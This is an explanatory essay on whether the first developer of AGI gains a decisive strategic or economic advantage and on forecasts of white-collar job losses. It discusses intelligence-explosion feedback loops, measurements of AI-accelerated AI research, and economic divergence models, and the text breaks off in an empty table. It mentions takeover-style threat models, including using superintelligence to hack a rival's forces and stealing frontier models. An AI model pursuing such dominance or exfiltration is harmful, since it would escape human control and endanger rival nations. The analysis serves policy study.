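# Whether the first to reach AGI takes all, and what happens to white-collar work

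## What is claimed about the first to reach AGI and about office work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do for pay, at least as well as they do it. Two predictions about AGI have become common among the people who build AI and the officials who make policy for it. The first is that whichever country or company reaches AGI first will gain a power advantage that no rival can overcome. The second is that AGI will eliminate a large part of white-collar work, meaning jobs that consist mainly of thinking, writing, calculating and communicating, usually in an office or at a computer. People often make the two predictions together. The arguments for them are different but share one premise.

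### What counts as AGI, and what counts as winning

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the best-known definition of AGI in its charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system therefore qualifies by doing better than people at work that someone would pay for, regardless of how it works internally. The definition is hard to apply for two reasons. Much valuable work is physical, so a system that outdid every lawyer and accountant but could not lay a pipe might still fail. The value of work also depends on its price. Once machines make a task cheap, it makes up less of the total value and work that only people can do makes up more, so the threshold moves as AI improves.

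In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines a rival concept, "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can, and can work alone for days or weeks on one assignment. It has no body, and its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition requires more skill than OpenAI's, leaves out manual work, and adds requirements for quantity and speed. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses "AGI" more strictly, for the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and places superintelligence far beyond that. A forecast that AGI will arrive in a given year is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

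"Winning" is an equally loose term. Suppose one actor, the leader, has built AGI and another, the follower, has not. The leader may have only a head start, or first-mover advantage, which means that it gains something from being first but rivals can later erode the gain by copying, buying, stealing or independently inventing the technology. Economists call this spread of technology diffusion. The United States had such a head start with the atomic bomb for four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949.

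A lasting lead is stronger than a head start because the gap holds or grows through ordinary competition. If the economic gap widens by itself, the leader has a decisive economic advantage. An economy that grows at 30% a year becomes about ten times larger relative to one that grows at 3% within a decade, without any hostile act. A decisive strategic advantage is the strongest kind of lead, large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals whatever they do. A follower that faces a lasting lead is poorer, but it may still have nuclear weapons, allies and control of its own territory, none of which would protect it against a decisive strategic advantage. Almost every important technology has given someone a head start, but this is poor evidence that AGI would give anyone dominance.

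### The race claim since 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the winner-take-all claim in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The essay is about what such a machine would mean for humanity and has little about competition between rival builders.

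In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that whether one project can dominate the others depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes days and the lead is several months, the leader finishes before any other project has started. If the transition takes decades, several projects probably complete it at about the same time, and none can dictate to the rest.

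Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries. *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that superintelligence will confer "a decisive economic and military advantage" and concludes that the United States must have it before China does. Aschenbrenner estimates that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, and that a few months might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion. Yet Aschenbrenner also thinks that security at American laboratories is so weak that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished model itself, and run its own intelligence explosion. Such a theft could erase the American lead, so the argument depends on secrecy as much as on speed.

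The White House action plan of July 2025, *Winning the AI Race*, describes a race for global dominance in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is closer to a lasting lead than to Bostrom's idea, because the benefits come from market share and standards, and there is no single moment when someone wins.

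Some heads of AI companies also worry about the power of such companies. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers a future in which power is spread among people to one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted in January 2026, Amodei ranks AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, because they own the data centres, have the expertise and reach up to hundreds of millions of users. However, a handful of companies could still compete with one another.

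### The forecasts about office work

Amodei's forecast set off the present debate about jobs. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Those figures are the reporters' paraphrase. The direct quotation describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". US unemployment was then a little over 4%, in a labour force of about 170 million, so the forecast amounts to roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

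The interview also describes how this would happen. Employers would stop opening new positions, then stop refilling those that people leave, and then replace staff with agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own. At the time, most customers used Anthropic's models for augmentation, where the AI helps a worker do a task. Amodei expected use to shift towards automation, where the AI does the task in the worker's place, within a couple of years or less. Other executives made similar predictions. Angelo (2026) recalls in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* that Ford's Jim Farley said AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States, at every level of seniority.

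Amodei restated the forecast in January 2026 with a milder verb. Axios quoted him as saying that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1 ...". A disrupted job may still exist, and the passage gives no unemployment rate. Much of the press kept the stronger reading. Kahn (2026), for example, wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the jobs "will be eliminated". The window was still one to five years, eight months after the first statement, so the latest date moved from May 2030 to January 2031. Amodei expected AI to be more capable than everyone in only one or two years. Kahn explains that the effect on jobs could take longer because Amodei thinks human-level AI will need time to spread through society.

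Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline in February 2026. He told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes at length, that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". Angelo's headline changed this to "all white-collar work". Suleyman later objected that he had spoken of tasks and "that does not mean jobs", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. The quotation does refer to tasks, although people who lose most of their tasks to a machine would have reason to worry about their jobs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects new and more demanding tasks to replace the automated ones.

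Amodei and Suleyman both sell the product whose power they describe, and Kahn reads Amodei's essay as partly a marketing message. That is a reason for caution, though some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money, such as the tax he suggested in the 2025 interview of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of a model. Past forecasts are a better guide. Early in 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found this largely true inside Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. Amodei had judged the technology well but overestimated how fast other firms would adopt it, and a forecast about jobs depends on both. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by May 2026 he had changed tone and was allowing that cheaper work might also find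 more buyers.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument about winning needs five premises.

- A1. AI can replace human cognitive labour cheaply and in quantity.
- A2. One actor reaches that point with a real lead over the next.
- A3. The lead widens, because AI speeds up AI research or because the leader's extra income buys further advantages.
- A4. Diffusion does not close the gap before the leader can use it.
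- A5. The leader can turn the gap into power that followers cannot resist, through arms, wealth or control of the market.

It follows that the first to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.

The argument about office work also has five.

- B1. AI can replace human cognitive labour cheaply and in quantity (the same premise as A1).
- B2. The tasks that AI does well enough make up most of what many office workers do.
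- B3. Employers use AI to automate those tasks, and do so within a few years.
- B4. Demand for the work does not grow enough, as its price falls, to keep the same number of people busy.
- B5. Those who lose their jobs, or never get a first one, do not soon find other work.

It follows that white-collar employment falls steeply and unemployment rises.

A1 and A2 alone support expecting a head start. Adding A3 and A4 makes the lead lasting, and A5 is needed to make it decisive. In the second argument, B5 is needed only for the claim about the unemployment rate. If B5 is false, half of entry-level office jobs could still disappear while the people who would have held them work elsewhere, perhaps for less. Long arguments are also weaker than they seem. A reader who gives each of five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. The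 conclusion could still come true if a premise is false, so its probability may be higher, but this argument alone supports only 33%.

Both arguments depend on being able to copy a trained model. Training is expensive, but a company can then run as many copies as its compute (the hardware that trains and runs AI models) allows. At the low end of Amodei's definition, a million copies would work at ten times human speed. Running all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much work as 42 million people on a 40-hour week, though Amodei notes that they would often have to wait for the physical world or for slower software. The first argument depends on a leader being able to set such a workforce to AI research or weapons design, and the second on a firm being able to rent part of it in place of its junior analysts. Both arguments would be much weaker if each copy cost as much to run as an employee's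 salary.

Beyond that premise, either argument can hold without the other. Suppose a dozen companies in several countries sell AI of about equal quality, and others give it away. Competition drives the price down, employers everywhere cut their office staff, and no supplier dominates anyone. A2 would then be false, but the second argument could still hold in full. Conversely, Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might confer a decisive advantage "even before being broadly deployed", for example by shutting down a rival's forces through hacking. In that case one state would dominate while most accountants kept their jobs. While compute is scarce, using chips to run AI researchers also leaves fewer to run AI paralegals.

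Some people hold one claim without the other. The White House plan aims for America to win the race and says that AI will complement workers' efforts without replacing them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes seriously the possibility that AI will eventually improve itself, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His denial challenges the steps after B1.

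By December 2026 AI can do a good deal of skilled office work. Axios reported that it was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products in January. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a staff of about 35 that advises the president. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. He offers this as a personal judgement with almost no data behind it, and many former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do next. Unemployment has not followed the forecasts so far. In July Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in the US rate, according to Fortune (2026). Suleyman's 18-month forecast runs until August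 2027, and Amodei's five-year forecast, counted from when he first made it, runs until May 2030.

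## Could AI that does AI research widen a small lead?

Premise A3 is that a lead widens once someone has it. The usual explanation is the feedback loop that Good called an intelligence explosion. How much this loop would widen a lead of only a few months depends on how strongly it feeds itself. It also depends on whether the lead is measured in capability or in time, because the two can change quite differently.

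### The loop and its brakes

AI research is largely trial and error. Researchers think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code, test it on small models, study the results, and put whatever worked into the next large training run. AI can take over this work in stages, starting with the coding, then running and repairing experiments, and perhaps eventually choosing what to try. The same staff then test more ideas each month. Some of those ideas reduce the computing power needed to train or run a model, so the company can train a more capable model or run more copies on the chips it already owns, and put the new copies to work on the research.

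This loop needs no new factories, so one company could run it privately. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish it from slower loops in which AI also improves the design of chips or expands their production. Those loops would involve suppliers in several countries and be hard to hide.

Two things make it harder for AI that does AI research to widen a lead. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Testing ideas also takes compute, so a company that suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips would have a long queue for the chips it had.

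### When progress accelerates

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on a ratio usually written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but if *r* is below 1 it slows down, even with AI doing all the research.

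The dividing line is 1 because at that value each doubling of software efficiency takes as long as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input doubles each time efficiency does. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. At *r* = 1 that ratio is exactly 1, and progress continues at a steady exponential pace. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, and at *r* = 0.8 about 119%. If the first doubling takes three months, the tenth takes about one month at *r* = 1.2 and about fourteen at *r* = 0.8.

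That calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice the work, but researchers duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. If doubling the workforce raises useful output by only 23% and *r* remains 1.2, progress still accelerates, but the tenth doubling takes a little over two months.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the ratio for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and argued that returns to software research could well be high enough for acceleration. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, with a central value for *r* of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a probability of about 60% that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into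 less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, which are based on the past work of human researchers. The range for *r* extends well above and below 1, so the historical data do not settle whether progress would accelerate. It is also difficult to tell from those data whether more researchers or more compute produced the gains, because both grew together.

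### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose the follower is six months behind, and that reaching some threshold makes either side progress four times as fast. The leader crosses it first. By the time the follower crosses it six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 6 × 4 = 24 months at the old pace, so the gap in capability has quadrupled. But the follower will still reach the leader's current level in six months.

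The table shows the gap under three assumptions, measured in months of progress at the old pace. In the last column, each side moves at four times the old pace for its first six months past the threshold, eight times for the next six, and sixteen times after that.

| Months since the leader crossed the threshold | Speed stays at four times | Same, but progress stops 40 months past the threshold | Speed doubles every six months |
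|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 24 | 16 | 48 |
| 18 | 24 | 0 | 96 |

If progress has a ceiling, the leader reaches it in month 10 and the follower in month 16, and then they are level. The leader has a large advantage for part of a year and loses it without making any mistake. The advantage lasts only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower cannot later undo. The ceiling could be a law of physics or just the point where further improvement stops mattering for the purpose at hand.

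If the speed-up keeps growing, the capability gap grows too, and a six-month delay could separate two very different generations of technology. A small lead is most dangerous to a rival in this case. But the follower still goes through the same stages six months later, unless the leader intervenes.

The delay itself grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, and crossing the threshold makes the leader four times as fast but the follower, who has fewer chips, only twice as fast. Counting from when the leader crosses the threshold, the follower reaches in month 26 the level that the leader reached in month 10, so the delay has grown from six months to sixteen. In economic models of the race, a speed-up of this kind is an input, and the question is whether the leader's extra income would buy the extra chips.

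### What the companies measured in 2026

The companies' own figures show a large change in how their researchers work, but are much weaker evidence about how fast the models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity. In a more direct test, successive models had to speed up the same program for training a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. However, the goal was fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure the ability to choose goals, which is much of a researcher's skill.

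Anthropic has a narrower measure of that skill. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. Because every example was a human mistake, these percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers in general, so the rise over five months is more informative.

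Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had similar doubts about another Anthropic staff survey, objecting that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

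OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a similar pattern. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than the humans did. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, though the company's compute had also grown a great deal. OpenAI believed it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. It did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

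Amodei (2026) went further the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Amodei gave this as one of two reasons for slowing development.

The best outside check came in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the question with access to Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its rate over the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI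 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

The figure is less certain than it looks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact it. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic's own estimate was at least close. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in the private version of the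 same document implied 1.97 by METR's calculation.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the pace of research work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. (Cotra is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment.) Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software gains in turn need both labour and compute for experiments. If these two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report working about twelve times as fast. The agreement is suggestive, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how much each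 input contributes, and the staff figure is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

At the measured rate, a six-month lead would become worth about eleven months of progress at the old pace. That gain is real but much smaller than the one in the worked example. It also assumes that the follower has no speed-up of its own, while OpenAI and Anthropic both report one.

### How the forecasts moved

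METR's estimate had an immediate effect on forecasts, most visibly those of the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes regular predictions and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had changed little. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar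 work would arrive before 2028.

They estimated these dates using several methods. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the growth in staff-reported speed-ups gives mid 2028. Their detailed model, restricted to the runs that match METR's finding, gives a median of February 2027. The spread is narrow, but most of the methods draw on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

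By the group's calculation, METR's estimate implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected less, 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These forecasts were too low, which favours the people who expected fast progress. They were also far enough off that one report moved the dates a long way, which is a reason to treat any particular month in 2027 with caution.

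### Chips, slow steps and leaks

A common objection is that extra researchers, human or artificial, are of little use without chips to test their ideas on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to continue into self-improvement, but notes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that meaningful progress in algorithms "tends to correlate with access to compute". How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace compute. Cotra's calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute held fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the progress and a hundred times gives ten, with no upper limit. If the two inputs instead work only in fixed proportions, extra labour adds nothing once every chip is in use.

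Cotra's formula is an assumption, and attempts to measure the relationship have produced conflicting results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour replaced each other easily in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the fact that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that better judgement means fewer wasted experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If chips turn out to be the limit, the advantage goes to whoever has the most of them, who may not have reached the threshold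 first.

Some steps of research may also resist automation, which would limit how fast the whole process can go. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% doesn't change, research goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to five times. OpenAI accepts that the least automatable tasks will take up more of its researchers' effort, and high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents produce. Anthropic expects human review of AI-written code to become such a limit. A larger worry is that AI lacks judgement about what to work on. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that brilliant ideas arrive years apart. It accepts that more training might never produce this judgement, in which case the trend would flatten, but thinks this unlikely. The share of work that stays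 slow has been shrinking, and the final speed-up depends heavily on where it stops. If it stops at 5%, research could go at most twenty times as fast.

Leaks affect the race more directly, because they shorten the delay. Researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and spies may take the rest. Lifland and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Anthropic evidently takes the risk seriously, since it said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the worked example, a follower that stole the leader's research model on the day it crossed the threshold would start accelerating at once. Even if the follower stayed behind in everything else, the gap would stay at six months of progress at the old pace instead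 of growing to 24.

Fast progress does make a slow theft less useful. If copying the leader's latest model and getting it to run takes three months, the thief is three months behind. At the old pace that hardly matters, but if progress is four times faster, those three months contain what used to be a year of progress, and at sixteen times faster, four years. A stolen model also comes without the chips to run it. A follower with a perfect copy and a tenth of the leader's compute could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, and would fall further behind from the day of the theft.

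## When does an economic lead grow, and when does it fade?

An AI lead can widen even if AI never speeds up AI research. A leader whose AI earns more money can buy more chips, put more AI to work, learn from using it, and earn still more. Meanwhile, its rivals copy its methods and build up their own hardware. Whether the lead grows or fades depends on whether the leader's reinvestment moves faster than its rivals' catching up.

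Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models this contest in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The paper defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens itself and that the follower cannot realistically close in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the lead is growing rather than on how large it is, so a 5% lead that feeds itself qualifies and a shrinking fivefold lead does not. Sytsma leaves open whether such a lead would also bring military or political dominance.

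### Four gaps and how they feed one another

The model has two economies, each with AGI that can do any job a person can do. It tracks four gaps between them:

- technology, meaning how productive each unit of human or AI labour is;
- deployment, meaning how much labour AI adds to that of people;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on;
- capital, meaning all other machines, buildings and equipment.

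Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10% and a gap of 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. With x for technology, z for deployment and k for capital, the gap in income per head is

Δy = 0.3Δk + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

Suppose the leader suddenly becomes twice as good as the follower in both technology and deployment. Its labour is then four times as productive as the follower's, but its income is only about 2.6 times as high, because it has no more machines and buildings than before. As it invests in more of them, its income rises to four times the follower's. Slower investment delays that rise but doesn't change the final ratio.

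If chips are plentiful, the first two gaps drive the rest. The technology gap shrinks as the follower copies, and grows as the leader learns from having more AI in use, since AI at work produces data for training a better version. The deployment gap shrinks as the follower's firms adopt AI too, and grows because better technology is worth using in more places. After the initial head start has faded, the yearly changes are

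change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

Here λx and λz are the rates at which each gap changes on its own, and they are negative if copying and catching up erode it. The strength of learning from deployment is β, and ρ is how strongly better technology leads to wider use. When both λs are negative, the lead widens if

βρ > λxλz

A technology lead produces a deployment lead, which adds to the technology lead. For the leads to grow, this reinforcement has to be stronger than their erosion.

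If λx = λz = −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own, and the right-hand side is 0.04. Suppose the leader starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment. If both feedbacks are 0.9, their product is 0.81, far above 0.04. Each lead grows to about 21% after one year and 47% after two, and after three years the leader is more than twice as good as the follower in both. If both feedbacks are 0.1, their product is 0.01, and each lead shrinks to about 5% in seven years. The leads hold steady if both feedbacks are 0.2. Because the same starting lead can grow or shrink, the size of a lead today is a poor guide to whether it will last.

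Nobody has measured either feedback for AGI, and Sytsma let each of them take any value from 0 to 1.

### When chips run short

A leader cannot deploy ever more AI without more chips. Once hardware is the limit, it learns only from the AI that it has the chips to run, so the loop has to pass through investment. Higher income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income. Let μ be how strongly an income lead feeds the hardware lead, and λh the rate at which the hardware lead changes on its own. If λx is negative and other investment responds quickly, the lead widens when

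βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx = λh = −0.2 and β = 0.9, the lead grows if μ is above about 0.036 and fades if it is below. Sytsma scales μ to correspond roughly to the share of GDP spent on extra AI infrastructure, so in this example a leader that spends 1% of GDP gradually loses its lead, while one that spends 10% keeps pulling away. His range runs from 0.3%, close to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, to 10%, which would be a wartime mobilisation. Even at 10%, the gap, measured as a logarithm, takes about four and a half years to double, compared with one year in the example with plentiful chips and strong feedback.

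A chip shortage slows the leader but does not necessarily help the follower. The richer side can expand its capacity faster, and the shortage then keeps the poorer side from catching up.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Since the true parameter values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Each of the eight combinations had 500 runs.

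| Head start | Gap closes in the long run (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

The gap closes in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start is. A longer head start makes a growing lead larger but has almost no effect on whether the lead grows. Sytsma treats a hundredfold gap as extreme divergence. To reach that gap from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for twenty years.

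Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) involved an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a technology lead is self-reinforcing (λx is above zero). These runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap. Another 80 runs reached it more slowly, through the reinvestment loop. Learning from deployment was enough on its own in only 2 runs, because hardware usually ran short first.

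### Why the shares are not probabilities

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew technology feedback, λx, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws should be above zero. A value above zero means that self-improvement already outweighs copying, and nothing else in the model is strong enough to reverse that, so the chosen range makes most runs diverge. Sytsma says that the analysis is not a forecast and that several of the ranges are speculative.

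Separating the runs with an intelligence explosion (positive technology feedback) from those without one is more informative. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had one, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. A reader who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance would then put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, and a reader who gives it a 90% chance would put it at about 70%. Even these figures depend on all the other ranges being right.

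The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automated research could speed up software progress three to six times, and uses four. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying, and that only the leader automates its research. A follower that automated its research six months later would get the same speed-up, which the estimate leaves out. The units also don't match, because the calculation gives a fixed amount, about 0.53, by which the logarithmic gap would grow each year, while the model multiplies the gap by this number to get its yearly growth. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the lead is larger than that, the model's gap grows faster than the estimate supports.

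"Divergent" also covers some mild outcomes. In 28% of all runs, the competition counted as divergent but the gap had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. In those runs the leader's income averaged about 30% more than the follower's, which would hardly give the leader power over its rival.

Sytsma assumes that AGI replaces human labour perfectly, so no task requires people and adding more AI never runs into a shortage of human workers. This assumption pushes the results towards divergence while people still do much of the work. In an appendix he relaxes it, and a lead in deployment then counts in proportion to AI's share of all effective labour. If that share is a fifth, running 10% more AI adds only about 2% to effective labour, and every loop that passes through deployment weakens accordingly. The loops strengthen again as AI takes over more of the work, so he concludes that imperfect substitution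 would change the timing of divergence but would not necessarily prevent it.

The model also leaves out trade between the two economies and assumes that AGI reliably does what its owners want. It further assumes that copying gets no easier as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if a wider gap did make catching up easier, some of the runaway gaps would level off at a very large but finite size.

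### What a follower could do

Sytsma repeated the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, adding countermeasures that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. One package, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to turn income into more hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on vendors to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

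Without an intelligence explosion, denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 30% of cases at its weakest setting and 93% at its strongest, while containment prevented it in 10% to 19%. With an explosion, even the strongest denial prevented the gap in only 12% of cases and delayed it by a little over a year in the rest. Containment prevented it in less than 1%. Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the explosion cases if it began while the gap was still small.

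The results without an explosion come from only about eighty runs. In the explosion cases, the countermeasures were weak by design. The strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50, so countermeasures could turn around only a run that was barely explosive. The model also leaves out how a country with a fifth of its rival's income would cut off that rival's chips. It might be able to if it or an ally controlled a step in chipmaking that the leader could not replace, but the leader would have had years to prepare.

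### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Sytsma's model, one side has to benefit more from feedback than the other. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a gap could become enormous even if both sides follow the same path. Today an economy cannot turn its output directly into more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the extra output would pay for still more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

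Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow at 3% a year. The follower needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. Now suppose growth accelerates in the same way in both economies, with the follower always 14 years behind. As with a six-month lead in AI research, the delay stays the same but more growth happens during it. The table shows how much larger the leader's economy would be than the follower's at each growth rate, if that rate held for 14 years.

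| Time for the economy to double | Leader's size relative to the follower | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
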